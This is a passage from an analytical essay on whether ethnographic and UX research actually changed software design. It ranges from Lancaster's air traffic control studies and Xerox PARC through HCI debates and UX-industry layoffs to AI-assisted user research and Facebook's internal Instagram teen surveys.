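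The computer scientists therefore left the ordering of the electronic strips in their prototype to the controllers. They also became wary of another idea generally popular with designers, letting users arrange the screen to suit themselves, because a rack that five people read at a glance has to look the same to all of them. Ian Sommerville's textbook *Software Engineering* has a related example. Controllers sometimes put aircraft on conflicting paths deliberately, intending to separate them in good time, so they may switch off the alarm that warns of such conflicts because it distracts them.

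The argument about sorting is persuasive, but it rests on watching controllers at work. Showing that automatic sorting is dangerous would have required comparing it with manual sorting and counting the conflicts controllers missed under each. For *Is Paper Safer?*, Mackay spent four months with a team of controllers in Paris and compared eight control rooms in France and the Netherlands. She concluded only that not enough was known to get rid of the paper strips.

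The sociologists changed a design decision within the project. The evidence for what would have happened without them is fairly good, though it rests on common design practice, which is weaker evidence than a dated specification. But the academics who made the decision had invited the sociologists to influence them, and they built a research prototype. There is no evidence that a working control room adopted it.

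The long survival of paper strips is weak evidence of the sociologists' influence, because strips also survived in countries where the Lancaster team had never worked. Writing some fifteen years after the first Lancaster papers, Potthast found in *Ethnography of a Paper Strip* that every centre controlling Germany's upper airspace except Maastricht still relied on them. Mackay gives a simpler reason for their survival, which is that many attempts at automation had failed because controllers would not give up their strips. Maastricht shows that a busy centre can do without paper, but not that handling strips was pointless, since controllers can also move and mark electronic ones by hand.

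The Lancaster work's influence on real control rooms is unproven, but it may not be zero. An official who had read the 1989 report might have quietly dropped a plan for automatic sorting, and that decision would have left no trace in the control room.

### What became of the PARC group

After the copier study, Suchman was able to hire, and in 1989 PARC set up a research area called Work Practice and Technology. Its four anthropologists and two computer scientists included Orr and the programmer Randall Trigg. The group took its model from Scandinavia, where computer scientists and trade unions designed systems together to promote workplace democracy. Suchman admits in *Consuming Anthropology* that inside Xerox the group played down the politics and promised better designs.

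A project with the California Department of Transportation, which began in 1995, shows what this arrangement allowed and how poorly it fitted the company. For two years, four of the researchers worked with a team of civil engineers in Oakland on a system for the engineers' project documents, which were partly on paper and partly electronic. Neither side paid the other. The researchers gave their time and some equipment, and the engineers gave theirs. The project produced a prototype that the engineers could use in their real work, and the study of how they did that work shaped the design throughout. But some Xerox managers thought the customer should be paying, and nobody was sure who would own the software. Suchman describes no Xerox product that came out of the project.

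By then PARC had apparently accepted the anthropologists' arguments, and their laboratory was called Knowledge and Practices. Suchman found that she had less room to disagree than when the computer scientists were sceptical and people expected her to argue with them openly. Once "practice" had become the laboratory's official theme, a different view of what it meant looked like disloyalty. Xerox's share price, which hardly interested researchers when she arrived in the late 1970s, now came up at every laboratory meeting. Criticism of the economics behind it seemed naive or ungrateful to people there.

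She gave an interview at PARC in August 1999, published as *I have, more than ever, a sense of the immovability of these institutions* (2000), a title taken from her own words. She left in 2000 and became a professor at Lancaster. Others from the founding group left around the same time. David Levy went to the University of Washington, and Jeanette Blomberg went to a consulting firm and later to IBM.

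Suchman is describing an argument she lost, and money is a simpler explanation, though it can't be the whole one. Xerox was heading for a financial crisis, and companies in trouble cut research that doesn't sell anything. Yet Xerox kept its social scientists, and in 2011 it still had groups of them at PARC, in Grenoble, and in Webster, New York. They had lost the freedom to question what the company was doing. Suchman points out that university staff can resist commercial demands by appealing to the university's commitments to education and the public good, whereas company staff are employed to meet those demands.

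PARC became a subsidiary in 2002 and sold its research to outside clients as well as to Xerox. Its article about the green button is partly an advertisement for this service. The article recommends ethnography as a way to "reduce corporate R&D risk" and advises companies to hire skilled ethnographers.

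## Why did so much fieldwork end as a list of tips for designers?

By the mid-2000s, HCI papers based on fieldwork usually ended with a section headed "Implications for Design", a few paragraphs or bullet points telling designers what to do about what the ethnographer had seen. In *Implications for Design* (2006), Dourish observed that papers without one tended to get worse reviews, though his evidence was only informal. Reviewers would write that a study was very interesting but that they didn't understand what it implied for design.

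The social scientists at Xerox and Lancaster had been more ambitious, questioning what designers believed about plans and automation. Much of the later fieldwork produced only tips for designers, and researchers argued for years about whether the ethnographers, the designers or the software was to blame.

### Fieldwork without the analysis

Designers turned to ethnography because they were unhappy with their usual ways of working out what a system had to do, which software engineers call capturing requirements. Formal specifications left out the know-how and unwritten arrangements that work depends on. An ethnographer who spent time in the office could presumably supply them.

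In *Representations and Requirements* (1994), Anderson argued that designers had misunderstood ethnography. Social scientists collect observations to find a pattern in them, and the ethnography is the written analysis of that pattern. Designers had collected observations without analysing them. Anyone with patience, time and ordinary social skills can visit a workplace and describe it, so designers who wanted only a description did not need ethnography.

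To show what was missing, Anderson reinterpreted Wendy Mackay's study of how people in a research laboratory customised their software. Programmers wrote the customised files, and colleagues with some technical knowledge passed them on to others who had little. Anderson compared the files to gifts, drawing on Lévi-Strauss's account of marriage among the Bororo of the Amazon as gift exchange. People who gave files away earned respect, and the gifts bound the group together through obligations. Without this comparison, a designer might conclude that the laboratory needed a faster way to distribute files. If the comparison is right, designers should be wary of a tool that measures and charges for each file.

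A second example is easier to use. Anderson's colleague Richard Harper found a group of designers who insisted on ink signatures on paper for every decision, although they did most of their business by email. The organisation kept rearranging its teams, cancelled projects could be revived, and new managers rarely felt bound by what their predecessors had agreed. People could also claim that an email had never arrived, but a signed sheet of paper was much harder to deny. Without this background the signatures look like waste, and a list of requirements would probably have included electronic approval.

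An engineer could act on this example by leaving the paper alone. The example supports Anderson's broader claim that ethnography can show designers when an apparent inefficiency does not need fixing. However, he does not report any system that changed as a result, and he leaves designers to work out what the customised files imply for their work, which is a lot to ask when they have a product to finish.

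A year later, *What Are Workplace Studies For?* (Plowman, Rogers and Ramage, 1995) reviewed the fieldwork published in computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW), the study of software for groups. The review covered 75 papers, according to Schmidt's *The critical role of workplace studies in CSCW* (1998). Few of them contained specific design guidelines, and most that offered any advice stopped at a few general recommendations. Plowman and colleagues attributed this partly to how little of the research had reached the prototype stage. They also saw a large mismatch between the ethnographers' accounts of social life and the information developers could use. According to *Experience Models* (2006), an EPIC conference paper, they advised researchers not to feel obliged to force design implications out of their material. Dourish's complaint in 2006 suggests that reviewers had not taken the advice.

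A review of publications can miss advice that people give in conversation. Schmidt points out that fieldwork findings typically reach designers through discussion in mixed teams, and often appear in print only in the designers' own papers. *From Workplace to Development*, another survey of these studies, argues that together they do offer designers valuable information. But it is still fair to say that a designer would have found few specific guidelines in the papers.

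### What software could not do

Perhaps the designers understood the advice but could not carry it out. Ackerman (2000) takes this view in *The Intellectual Challenge of CSCW*. He calls the difficulty the social–technical gap, the distance between what people need from software when they deal with one another and what engineers know how to build.

His main example is a web standard called the Platform for Privacy Preferences, or P3P. A website would declare its privacy practices in a form browsers could read. The browser would compare them with preferences the user had set, and then proceed, ask the user or leave the site. The designers also wanted the browser to hand over personal data automatically whenever a site's practices matched the user's preferences. They left this out of the first version, partly because nobody was confident of doing it well.

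Ackerman illustrates the difficulty with his home telephone number, which he might hide from students but give to colleagues. Software can easily separate these two groups, but he might also want to give the number to one prized undergraduate for a consultation. In ordinary life he would do this without much thought, whereas the software would make him stop and reclassify the student. P3P described how a site would use data along eight dimensions, and Ackerman thought that nobody knew how to build a suitable interface for them. People make finer distinctions than such a system can record. They also change roles without announcing it, and often leave it unclear which role they are in.

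Many earlier papers had blamed designers for not understanding the social world. Ackerman disagreed, partly because of his own experience. The first version of Answer Garden, his system for sharing expertise, had one role for people who asked questions and another for experts who answered them. Since everyone knows about some things and asks about others, the second version let everyone do both. He didn't think this improvement showed he was especially clever, because technical researchers throughout the field were learning the same lesson. They had accepted that software should be flexible but still didn't know how to make it flexible enough.

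This helps to explain why the tips were so often useless. "Allow for informal roles" may be correct, and a designer may agree with it and still not know what to program. Ackerman suggested looking for partial solutions with known drawbacks, and his examples were things an engineer can build. One was a video link that distorted the picture so colleagues could see that someone was in the room but not what they were doing. Another was a small program that would warn users of a privacy problem and leave the decision to them.

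Ackerman concluded that it was unknown whether neural networks might close the gap. That part of his argument is now dated, because a user can tell a language model about an exception in an ordinary sentence, and the model can take account of the context in a way that no menu of preferences could. The model may still misjudge what to disclose to whom, but software no longer has to be as rigid as the systems Ackerman described.

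### Who gets to design

Dourish was less interested in whether designers could use the advice than in why everyone expected ethnographers to supply it. He raised four issues.

The first, which he took largely from Anderson, was the loss of theory. What ethnographers learn depends on who they are and how the people they study see them, and the finished work is an interpretation. Treating ethnography as just a way to collect facts ignores this and makes the ethnographer a kind of tape recorder. A list of facts about when people work and how they talk leaves out the reasoning that made those facts important.

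The second issue was power. Engineering research gets far more money than social science, and Dourish thought its demands tended to override social ones. Requiring implications for design made designers the gatekeepers, because a study counted only if they could use it. It also fixed a division of labour in which ethnographers report on people's lives, designers alone decide what to make, and the people in the study receive the result. Dourish noted that computer scientists themselves are wary of becoming mere programmers for other sciences. An ethnographer's most useful advice may be that a system should not exist, and people who have already decided to build it are poor judges of that advice.

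His third issue was the assumption that people use a technology just as its designers intended. Ethnographers find that people work out what a technology is for as they use it. Daniel Miller and Don Slater had studied the internet in Trinidad, where emigration had scattered many families. Trinidadians used it to keep up family ties that were central to their idea of being Trinidadian. The study recommended no features, but it challenged the common belief that the internet was a "virtual" world separate from everyday life. Dourish did not want designers to close Ackerman's gap. He thought it was "where all the interesting stuff happens", because people will always adapt what they are given.

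The last issue was what ethnographers' descriptions are for. Suchman had compared designers' demands for objective, usable accounts of workers with what colonial administrators once demanded of anthropologists. She wanted ethnographers to bring designers and users together instead of describing one to the other. Dourish admired this idea but saw that meetings between particular people in a particular place are hard to turn into a product for everyone. The colonial comparison is strained when the worst outcome is a word processor that is awkward to use, but it is more apt when an employer pays for the study and the employees have no say in what happens next.

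Of the four issues, the division of labour matters most for how a technical team is organised. Dourish proposed a narrower remedy, which concerned how reviewers should judge papers. He did not object to design recommendations as such, and he named the Lancaster control-room project as a success, but he denied that recommendations were the right measure of an ethnography's worth.

Some readers nevertheless took him to mean that ethnography was no use to designers. Dourish (2007), in *Responsibilities and Implications*, replied that ethnography's implications could go deeper than a list of features. He wrote that if an ethnographer came back knowing only that a device should be green, fit in a handbag and run for three weeks on two AA batteries, there might not be much to the ethnography.

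Dourish's best example concerns emotion. Some computer scientists were trying to build systems that would detect a user's emotional state and respond to it. The anthropologist Lila Abu-Lughod had described Bedouin in Egypt's Western Desert who kept up a stoical front but dropped fragments of poetry, full of longing or grief, into everyday conversation. Dourish concluded that people express emotion to one another according to shared rules, and that it is not simply a private state for a machine to detect. A system called Affector, which followed this idea, was meant to let people convey emotion to each other and did not try to model what they felt.

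The decision is specific, and other researchers in the area were building the obvious alternative. But Affector came out of research that Dourish had helped write up, so he hardly needed persuading. Abu-Lughod's fieldwork had nothing to do with computers. Her case shows that a designer can learn from anthropology without hiring an anthropologist, but that someone has to work out what the anthropology means for the design.

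### Four answers

In Denmark, some computer scientists were already doing the fieldwork themselves. In *Make Room for Ethnography in Design*, Simonsen and Kensing (1998) answered Gail Bader and James Nyce, who had argued that cultural analysis would never become a routine part of software development because developers wanted rules of behaviour and ethnographers offered interpretations. Simonsen and Kensing replied that they and their colleagues had been using ethnographic techniques since 1990, in ten design projects with organisations in Denmark and the United States. They observed people at work, interviewed and recorded them, and then designed the system and the new working arrangements with them. For a project at a radio station, they also visited two stations abroad to compare equipment, organisation and programs. On other projects, similar visits led users to reject their own first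 ideas for new technology.

Bader and Nyce had complained that developers reduce ethnography to data collection. Simonsen and Kensing answered that a borrowed technique should be judged by its effects on the field that borrowed it. This is the right standard for a design team, but it requires evidence of those effects. Simonsen and Kensing describe one of their own earlier projects as one of "very few examples" that proved specific consequences for a design, which weakens their case that the method works. They also designed for particular organisations, where they could meet the users, and acknowledged that developing a product for unknown buyers was different.

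Their approach ends the division of labour between ethnographer and designer by leaving out the ethnographer. This would probably not have surprised Anderson, who said that designers could do useful fieldwork without ethnography in his sense. A technical field can therefore take up social scientists' methods and change its designs without employing any social scientists.

Dourish and the sociologist Graham Button took nearly the opposite approach in 1998. They proposed technomethodology, which would connect the foundations of system design with ethnomethodology, the branch of sociology that studies how people produce order in everyday activities. They wanted sociological ideas to affect how engineers think about systems in general, so that each new project would not need its own list of recommendations.

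Schmidt illustrates how fieldwork could shape a system's architecture. Studies of control rooms had shown that people move constantly between working alone and working together, while monitoring what their colleagues are doing. Yet software makers had built operating systems for individual work, so anyone who wanted to add sharing had to build it into a separate "cooperative" word processor or drawing program. Schmidt argued that the operating system should provide these functions to every program. This proposal would change far more than a tip about one screen would, and it follows fairly directly from the fieldwork.

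Schmidt also claimed that the most influential workplace studies had not aimed to produce design recommendations. He said they showed how people coordinate their work, which led computer scientists to build experimental systems that kept users aware of each other's activities. Schmidt makes a good case that fieldwork changed what CSCW researchers worked on. But his examples are research systems and software models. He does not name a commercial product that fieldwork changed, and he wrote that the technology still had "a long way to go".

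By 2009, Button was arguing against people who thought as Dourish did. Computers had spread from offices into the rest of life, and some researchers wanted a new, less utilitarian ethnography to suit the change. In *Ethnography Considered Harmful*, Andrew Crabtree, Tom Rodden, Peter Tolmie and Button objected that these researchers were replacing detailed studies of what people do with cultural interpretations and with criticism of design itself. Dourish's use of Bedouin poetry fits that description well. The paper got a session and a panel at that year's CHI conference, and *CHI considered useful*, a GroupLens blog post by someone attending for the sixteenth time, calls the event the most entertaining ever held at CHI.

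Crabtree and his colleagues have the stronger argument when a team already knows roughly what it is building. The Lancaster sociologists could advise against automatic sorting because they had watched what controllers did with each strip. A cultural interpretation of flying would not have led them to that advice. Close observation is less clearly useful when the question is whether a whole line of research rests on a mistake, as Dourish believed attempts to detect emotion did.

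Many engineers would say that advice nobody can build from deserves to be ignored. Simonsen and Kensing come close to this view when they say that design is about what works, and that designers can't be expected to care about ethnographies as such. *Fieldwork for Design* lists the usual complaints, including that ethnography takes too long and offers only snapshots of current practice. *Breaking Out of the Ivory Tower* recounts interviews in which design practitioners gave their reasons for not using academic work, including that it was hard to find, hard to read and not actionable.

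Advice is usable if it would change which design a team chooses or whether it builds one at all. Most of the tips don't meet that standard. "Support flexibility," for example, is compatible with almost any design, so it cannot change a decision. But usable advice doesn't have to tell a team to add something. "Keep the paper signatures" gives a programmer nothing to write, yet it rules out a feature that a team might otherwise have spent months on.

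*Experience Models* proposes a compromise, a diagram of the fieldwork's main finding that is simple enough to draw on a whiteboard in a few seconds. For example, a financial company wanted its customers to take a more active part in investing. The researchers found that people distinguished between real, play and foundational money, and became more engaged when they considered the money real. The team then moved towards playful ways of learning about investment and away from supplying large amounts of information. A cleaning-products company was reportedly still using its own diagram seven years later. This evidence comes from a consultancy that makes such diagrams, and a company can keep one for years without basing a decision on it. Still, a diagram preserves some of the analysis that Anderson and Dourish wanted, in a form that a busy team might look at.

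### What patents can measure

Most of this dispute rests on examples that the participants chose themselves. *Breaking Out of the Ivory Tower* takes a more systematic approach, analyzing about 70,000 US patent citations, up to 2018, to papers from leading HCI conferences. Patents cited 20.1 percent of the papers from the four main conferences, compared with 9.7 percent of leading publications across science and 11 percent of research on natural language processing. At UIST, a conference for new interface technology, the share was between 60 and 80 percent over a twenty-year period.

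These figures are hard to reconcile with the complaint that industry ignores HCI research. They also suggest that any influence is slow, since patents came an average of 10.5 years after the papers they cited. By then, academic researchers had largely stopped citing those papers.

A patent's citation of a paper shows only that someone knew of the paper, because applicants must disclose even work they mention only to show how their invention differs. In one set of interviews, 36 inventors rated 44 percent of their patents' citations to science as important or very important and 34 percent as background, while the remaining 22 percent were neither.

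The evidence is weaker still for social scientists, because patents rarely cite theory or social research, so they shouldn't be credited with the 20 percent. But the low rate for social research isn't good evidence that it failed, either. Patents protect inventions, and much of the best advice from fieldwork is to leave something alone. NYNEX's decision not to buy new workstations, for example, produced no invention to patent.

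The count also leaves out books, such as Suchman's *Plans and Situated Actions*, because the study covers only conference papers. It misses indirect influence too. If a sociologist's account of a control room prompts a computer scientist to build a system that shows people what their colleagues are doing, a later patent will probably cite only the computer scientist.

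## Did user researchers inside companies steer the products?

Unlike academic fieldworkers, UX researchers in product companies work for the same employer as the designers, can see the designers' plans, and can share findings without first getting them through journal review. If social research steers products anywhere, it should do so in these companies. There is little evidence on whether it does, because companies seldom publish how they make product decisions. One of the few published examples that includes a financial figure concerns the wording of a button.

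### How a study comes about

Nielsen (2023) recalls in *UX Angst of 2023-24* that few companies had UX jobs in the 1980s, and most of those had one UX person supporting thousands of programmers. That person was often a "team of one" who did the research, the concept and the visual design. UXPA Magazine's *The Evolution of UX Research* describes how companies then began to hire dedicated researchers, who could run more studies and spend longer on each. Nielsen thinks that UX as a whole grew from about 1,000 people worldwide to almost 3 million in forty years. He also writes that it triples every decade, which would have produced only about 80,000 people, so these are rough guesses.

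Revenue was a large part of UX's appeal to companies. Baker (2026) connects UX's growth in the late 2010s with widely cited studies, including one by the research firm Forrester in which good UX raised a website's conversion rate (the share of visitors who go on to buy or sign up) by 200 percent. Anthropologists in industry also adopted the UX label. Amirebrahimi (2016) argues that they thereby lost much of what had set them apart, such as their knowledge of other cultures and grounding in theory. Anderson had made a similar complaint about designers who wanted observations without analysis.

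Practitioners told Great Question that researchers often report to the head of design. This is awkward because their job includes finding fault with designs. Some researchers work in a central group that takes requests from many teams, and others work within one product team. Christiana Lackner, who heads research on construction software at Autodesk, prefers to have researchers within a product team. She explains on the podcast Awkward Silences that a complicated product takes a long time to learn, so a researcher who arrives as a consultant is slow to become useful.

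A study usually begins when someone such as a product manager, who decides what a team builds next, asks a question. The researcher runs a project to answer it and hands over the findings, and other people make the decision. Judd Antin, who led research and design teams at Yahoo, Meta and Airbnb, told the podcast Awkward Silences that researchers had spent ten or fifteen years working reactively like this. He added that people's first question is usually not the real one, so an experienced researcher has to work out what they are trying to decide.

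The findings can easily come too late. Lang, in *Hopeful Futures for UX Research*, estimates that one researcher can do about three good projects a quarter. Antin says, exaggerating only a little by his own account, that most researchers he knows have twelve to eighteen going at once. At Lang's rate, twelve projects would take a year, and by then the team may well have released the product. The researcher can instead hurry or refuse some of the work.

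Meanwhile, product teams have learned to study users without the research department. User Interviews calls those who study users without having research in their job title "people who do research". Lang reports that teams had two of them for every dedicated researcher in 2021 and 2022, and five by 2024.

### Seven characters

Antin gives an example from Airbnb, where researchers found that the words on a button scared people. "We changed seven characters and made Airbnb millions of dollars," he says, as quoted in Lenny Distilled's *The UX Research reckoning is here*. Companies like Airbnb constantly run A/B tests, which show two versions of a page to different users and compare the results. Antin argues that such a test can identify the better version but rarely explains why it is better. A team could try many labels without guessing that customers were frightened.

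This case does fairly well on the four questions. An engineer could find the label in the product, and Airbnb would otherwise have kept the old wording, at least until somebody tested a better one. But "millions of dollars" is too vague to check, and the claim comes from someone who led research at the company. It's also unclear who approved the new wording and how long it lasted. The study probably did change the product, but the change served a goal Airbnb already had, which was to get more people to press the button. Similarly, the psychologists at NYNEX answered a question about seconds that the company had already decided was important.

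### Antin's argument

In 2023, after leaving Airbnb, Antin published the article "The UX Research Reckoning Is Here". Companies had been laying off researchers, which prompted him to ask whether research had been worth what they paid for it. He argued that it had delivered much less than it should have, largely because researchers were doing the wrong kind of work.

Antin divides research into three levels. Macro research deals with strategy, such as whether a travel company should start offering stays of a month or more. Micro research includes usability tests and eye tracking, and might show why customers abandon the payment page. Middle-range research lies between the two, and a typical example is a study of how families plan their holidays. Antin thinks researchers spend too much of their time on this middle level. Lenny Rachitsky, who interviewed him for a podcast in January 2024, sums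 up the objection by saying that these topics are interesting but don't do enough for the business.

Research at the middle level is easy to ignore because it seldom informs a decision that somebody has to make. Somebody has to decide whether to offer long stays, and will want evidence first. Somebody is probably already trying to fix the payment page, and can run an experiment afterwards to see how many more people pay. The study of families may be the best social science of the three, but everyone can agree with it and carry on as before. "Support flexibility" and the other tips that ended so many HCI papers have the same weakness.

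Antin does see some value in general knowledge of users. UserTesting (2024), a vendor of research software, reports him saying that every usability study he had seen also produced broader insights. He would therefore collect much of the middle-range knowledge as a by-product of small studies. This seems optimistic, because watching people struggle with a payment page won't reveal much about how they chose their destination.

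His other charge, more serious for measuring influence, is that some research is "user-centered performance", which looks like attention to users but is not meant to teach anyone anything. In Lenny's Podcast's *The UX Research reckoning is here* (2024), he describes it as work people do to signal their devotion to customers, "not because we want to make a different decision". The clearest example is a study that a manager orders to confirm a decision already made. However well the researcher carries it out, the study doesn't steer the product, because the team would have built the same thing anyway.

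Antin calls the practice "hugely common", though this is an impression, not a count. The way researchers judge their own work gives him some support. *Navigating the Turbulence*, UserTesting's summary of User Interviews' 2025 survey, reports that 83 percent rely on praise from colleagues or similar signals to tell whether they have had an impact. Researchers who tell managers what they hoped to hear are likely to earn plenty of praise. A researcher could guard against this by asking, before starting a study, which result would change the plan.

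### What the critics said

Some readers thought Antin was blaming researchers for managers' decisions. According to *The UX Research reckoning is here*, Video Highlight's summary of the podcast, he replied that he had not meant to. Another complaint, according to Recall's summary, was that he had failed to take responsibility as a research leader himself.

In *Responding to the reckoning*, Abioye (2024) also rejects the diagnosis. Abioye, a researcher at Meta, had worked in several industries for almost ten years and had seen plenty of practical research with definite results. Companies had judged researchers by their effect on the business long before 2022, so if researchers had been doing the wrong kind of work, their quarterly reviews would have shown it.

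The argument from reviews is weaker than it looks, because a manager who had ordered a confirming study would have been satisfied with it. More than half the researchers in the 2025 survey also said return on investment did not dictate their priorities. But the complaint about blame is largely right. If researchers work on request, the people making the requests share responsibility for the topics. *Identifying the Barriers to Human-Centered Design in the Workplace* (2024) supports this view. The factors that UX professionals describe in it include "Competing Visions" and "Moving Fast and Breaking Things", and the underlying dimensions are speed and clarity of vision. Managers control both far more than researchers do, though UX professionals have some interest in saying so. Antin himself now says that research leaders should define what a full workload is and back researchers who turn work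 down.

In *The Long Accommodation*, Bakhshi thinks the profession made nearly the opposite mistake from the one Antin describes: researchers gradually gave up their authority as a discipline to fit into their organisations. Bakhshi agrees that research must address the question a company faces, but gives equal weight to validity, meaning whether the evidence supports the claim. On this view, moving still closer to the business could make things worse. A product manager can get a quick answer from many people, so a researcher's answer is worth waiting for only if it is more likely to be true.

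Other critics objected to the emphasis on profit. A company already has many people looking after its revenue, and researchers are there partly to speak for users when that is inconvenient. If researchers also choose their questions by what will make money, it is hard to see why the company needs a separate department for them. Antin told Awkward Silences that this was not a zero-sum choice. He wants the researcher to be a "matchmaker" between what the business needs and what users want, and he doubts he has ever seen evidence that enough focus on users leads to success by itself. Abioye disagrees with him about the past but also wants researchers and product managers to share the goal of sustainable revenue.

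Matchmaking works for the Airbnb button because customers wanted to feel safe and Airbnb wanted them to continue. It offers no guidance when the two interests conflict, as when researchers find that a profitable product harms its users. A department that looks only for shared interests is also less likely to discover such a conflict.

### The boom and the layoffs

Many of the figures for the boom come from job advertisements on the site Indeed. The Jawbreaker's *What the heck is going on with the UX job market?* credits the analysis to Kathryn Brookshier, a UX manager at Indeed. In Nielsen's account of the data, openings for UX researchers peaked in 2022, at 466 percent above their 2018 level, although people usually remember 2020 and 2021 as the boom years. By 2023 openings had fallen by 73 percent.

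Abioye, also citing Indeed, gives the rise as 566 percent for researchers and 265 percent for designers, but both figures are almost certainly the 2022 level as a percentage of the 2018 level, which someone mistook for the increase. If there were 100 openings for researchers in 2018, a rise of 466 percent makes 566, and a 73 percent fall from there leaves 153. That matches Nielsen's report that the 2023 number was 53 percent above that of 2018. A rise of 566 percent would have left 180. For designers, a 71 percent fall from 265 leaves 77, and Nielsen reports that their openings were down 23 percent on 2018.

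In September 2023, Nielsen found the figures reassuring because research openings were still well above their level of five years earlier. He called the years from 2020 to 2022 an unsustainable bubble. But openings kept falling. The Jawbreaker cites the consultant Lawton Pybus, who found that listings in January 2024 were 89 percent below their 2022 peak. If his count is comparable with the earlier one, openings were by then nearly 40 percent below their 2018 level.

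Most people who already had research jobs kept them, which counts of job openings don't show. In a User Interviews survey of 929 people, also reported by The Jawbreaker, 11 percent had lost their jobs between May 2022 and May 2023, and 43 percent had lost research colleagues. The true share who lost their jobs may be somewhat higher, because people who left the profession were less likely to answer.

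### Bad research or bad times?

If companies laid off researchers because the researchers had no influence, we would expect researchers to have been cut faster than other staff and rehired slowly when money returned. In an ordinary downturn, they would have lost jobs at about the same rate as everyone else.

Fortune (2023) reported in November that Indeed's postings for software development were also down, by 51.3 percent. Programmers clearly influence software, so a fall in postings doesn't by itself show that user researchers lacked influence. Research openings fell further, but they had also risen very fast. AI can't have started the decline, because much of it came before the current AI tools. Indeed Hiring Lab's *The US Tech Hiring Freeze Continues* (2025) calculates that nearly half the net fall in tech postings between their peak and July 2025 came before the release of ChatGPT in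 late 2022.

Sources disagree about whether companies singled out researchers for layoffs. The Jawbreaker says UX staff were probably hit disproportionately, and Abioye says the same of researchers. Lang saw no evidence of this outside individual companies. Center Centre's *Why is the UX Job Market Such a Mess Right Now?* calls the idea a myth and points out that only a few hundred of the 21,000 people Meta laid off in 2022 and 2023 worked in UX. But UX staff were a small part of Meta to begin with, so it would be more useful to compare the share of UX staff who lost their jobs with the share of engineers who did.

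The 2025 survey has a similar flaw. UserTesting concludes that researchers were less affected by layoffs because 21 percent of respondents reported layoffs of researchers, compared with 26 percent for designers and 24 percent for engineers. But a company with five researchers and five hundred engineers is much more likely to lay off at least one engineer than at least one researcher, even if everyone faces the same risk. Researchers could therefore have been laid off at a higher rate than engineers.

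Some later cuts don't seem to have been caused by a downturn. Elias's *Google cuts more than 100 design-related roles in cloud unit* reports that in October 2025 Google laid off more than 100 people in design-related roles in the unit, including some on its "quantitative user experience research" teams. Google could afford to keep these researchers but cut them to free money for AI. The layoffs came as sales reached record highs, according to CRN's *Google Cloud Layoffs Hit Employees As Sales Reach Record Highs*.

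The layoffs of 2022 and 2023 were probably mostly due to the business cycle, made worse by the hiring spree before them. The Google cuts were more of a judgement about value. But a company can reasonably cut researchers whose findings it used if it thinks product managers can now collect the evidence themselves, and it can keep paying for research done only for show. So the layoffs and the hiring boom are both poor evidence of how much influence researchers had.

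By 2025 the market was unsettled but no longer collapsing. Lang cites a survey in which about a third of companies were laying off UX staff, a third were hiring and a third doing neither. *Nielsen Norman Group* (2026), from The Human2AI, summarises a January 2026 report by the UX consultancy of that name. According to the report, the market first showed signs of stability in late 2024. Senior and generalist jobs were coming back faster than entry-level ones, and the consultancy regarded this as a lasting change in the profession.

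### When anyone can interview a user

Dave Hora, a consultant who was the first researcher at six organisations, explained on the podcast Awkward Silences why entry-level research jobs had disappeared. Arranging to talk to users was once difficult, which he called "a real moat" for researchers. Now a product team can email its users and talk to them the same week, perhaps not well, but without waiting for a specialist.

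AI has left user researchers' role even less protected. In the 2025 survey, 80 percent of researchers used AI, up 24 percentage points from a year earlier, and 41 percent viewed it negatively. Nielsen Norman Group's *AI in UX*, a survey of 521 practitioners published in October 2026, found that over 99 percent had access to AI tools at work. They used the tools most for desk work, such as writing code and reading up on a subject, and least for work with users. Most expected their roles to stay important or grow, but researchers and designers felt significantly less secure in their jobs than product managers did.

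The reluctance to use AI with users may not last, because the tools are already good at some of that work. *What UX Tasks Will AI Be Able to Do, and When?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes a study by Yuting Deng and colleagues that compared 139 interviews run by an AI moderator with 24 run by professionals. The AI's interviews were as deep, covered more themes and cost about a fifth as much. But in a much smaller experiment, with 20 participants, people did only 34 percent of the talking with an AI moderator, compared with 64 percent with a human one. AI reviewers that watched a recording of one usability test found three of the four problems an experienced researcher had found, though one reviewer also raised six false alarms.

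Nielsen predicts that by 2030 AI will do better than people at every UX task whose result someone can check. People would still decide what is worth doing and get the team to agree. His date is a guess, but the division of labour is plausible, and it would leave researchers with the work where their record is weakest. Cheap interviews solve the problem of studies that arrive a year late, but when a manager has already decided and wants a study to confirm the decision, they only make that study cheaper.

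Microsoft Design's *The Great UXR Transformation* describes a more ambitious future for the company's researchers. It argues that the model's behaviour matters more in an AI product than the screens around it, so researchers should help choose the prompts, the data for fine-tuning (further training that adjusts an already trained model) and the criteria for evaluating the output. They would run many small studies instead of a few large ones, combine interviews with statistics and experiments, and learn enough about language models to talk to the engineers. They would also turn findings about users into hypotheses about the model, for example that more people will complete a task if the model first asks a clarifying question.

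These are technical decisions, and they matter far more than the label on a button. Microsoft Design warns that other disciplines "won't wait for us" if researchers don't change how they work, which suggests that researchers' place in these decisions is not yet secure. The guide is mostly about what researchers should do, and it gives no example of a model that changed because of a researcher. It recommends that a researcher and an engineer try five to ten difficult inputs together, adjust the prompts on the spot and write down what changed. If Microsoft's teams keep those notes, it will be much easier to tell what their researchers changed than it was at Airbnb.

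## What happened when company researchers found that a product did harm?

Antin's matchmaking leaves unresolved the conflict between users' interests and the company's. That conflict is best documented at Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021. Earlier that year Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave a large collection of the company's internal documents to the press and the US authorities, and lawyers suing the company have since obtained many more. Many of the company's researchers had trained in psychology and others in computer science or statistics, and it is often unclear who had which background.

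### Teenagers and Instagram

In September 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that Facebook knew from its own research that its app Instagram was bad for many teenage girls. The most quoted evidence was a slide headed "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls."

The slide summarised a survey that staff presented internally in November 2019. Digital Wellbeing's *The Facebook Files on Instagram Harms* gives the sample as 22,410 people in six countries. According to the notes in Facebook's *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1*, each person answered yes-or-no questions about six "hard life moments", such as loneliness, family stress and body image problems, drawn at random from a list of 22. The questions asked about experiences anywhere in the past 30 days, not just on Instagram. Anyone who said yes then got more questions about one of those experiences, including whether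 Instagram had made it better, made it worse or had no impact. After this selection, fewer than 150 teenage girls answered the questions about body image and Instagram.

Among girls who already had body image problems, about a third said Instagram made them worse, 22 percent said it made them better, and 45.5 percent said it had no impact. Raychoudhury (2021), the company's head of research, objected in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* that this was not a third of all girls. The Journal had mentioned this, but in half a sentence that was easy to miss. On the other 11 issues, more girls said that Instagram helped than that it hurt. Among those who had felt sad in the past month, 57 percent said it made things better and 9 percent said it made them worse.

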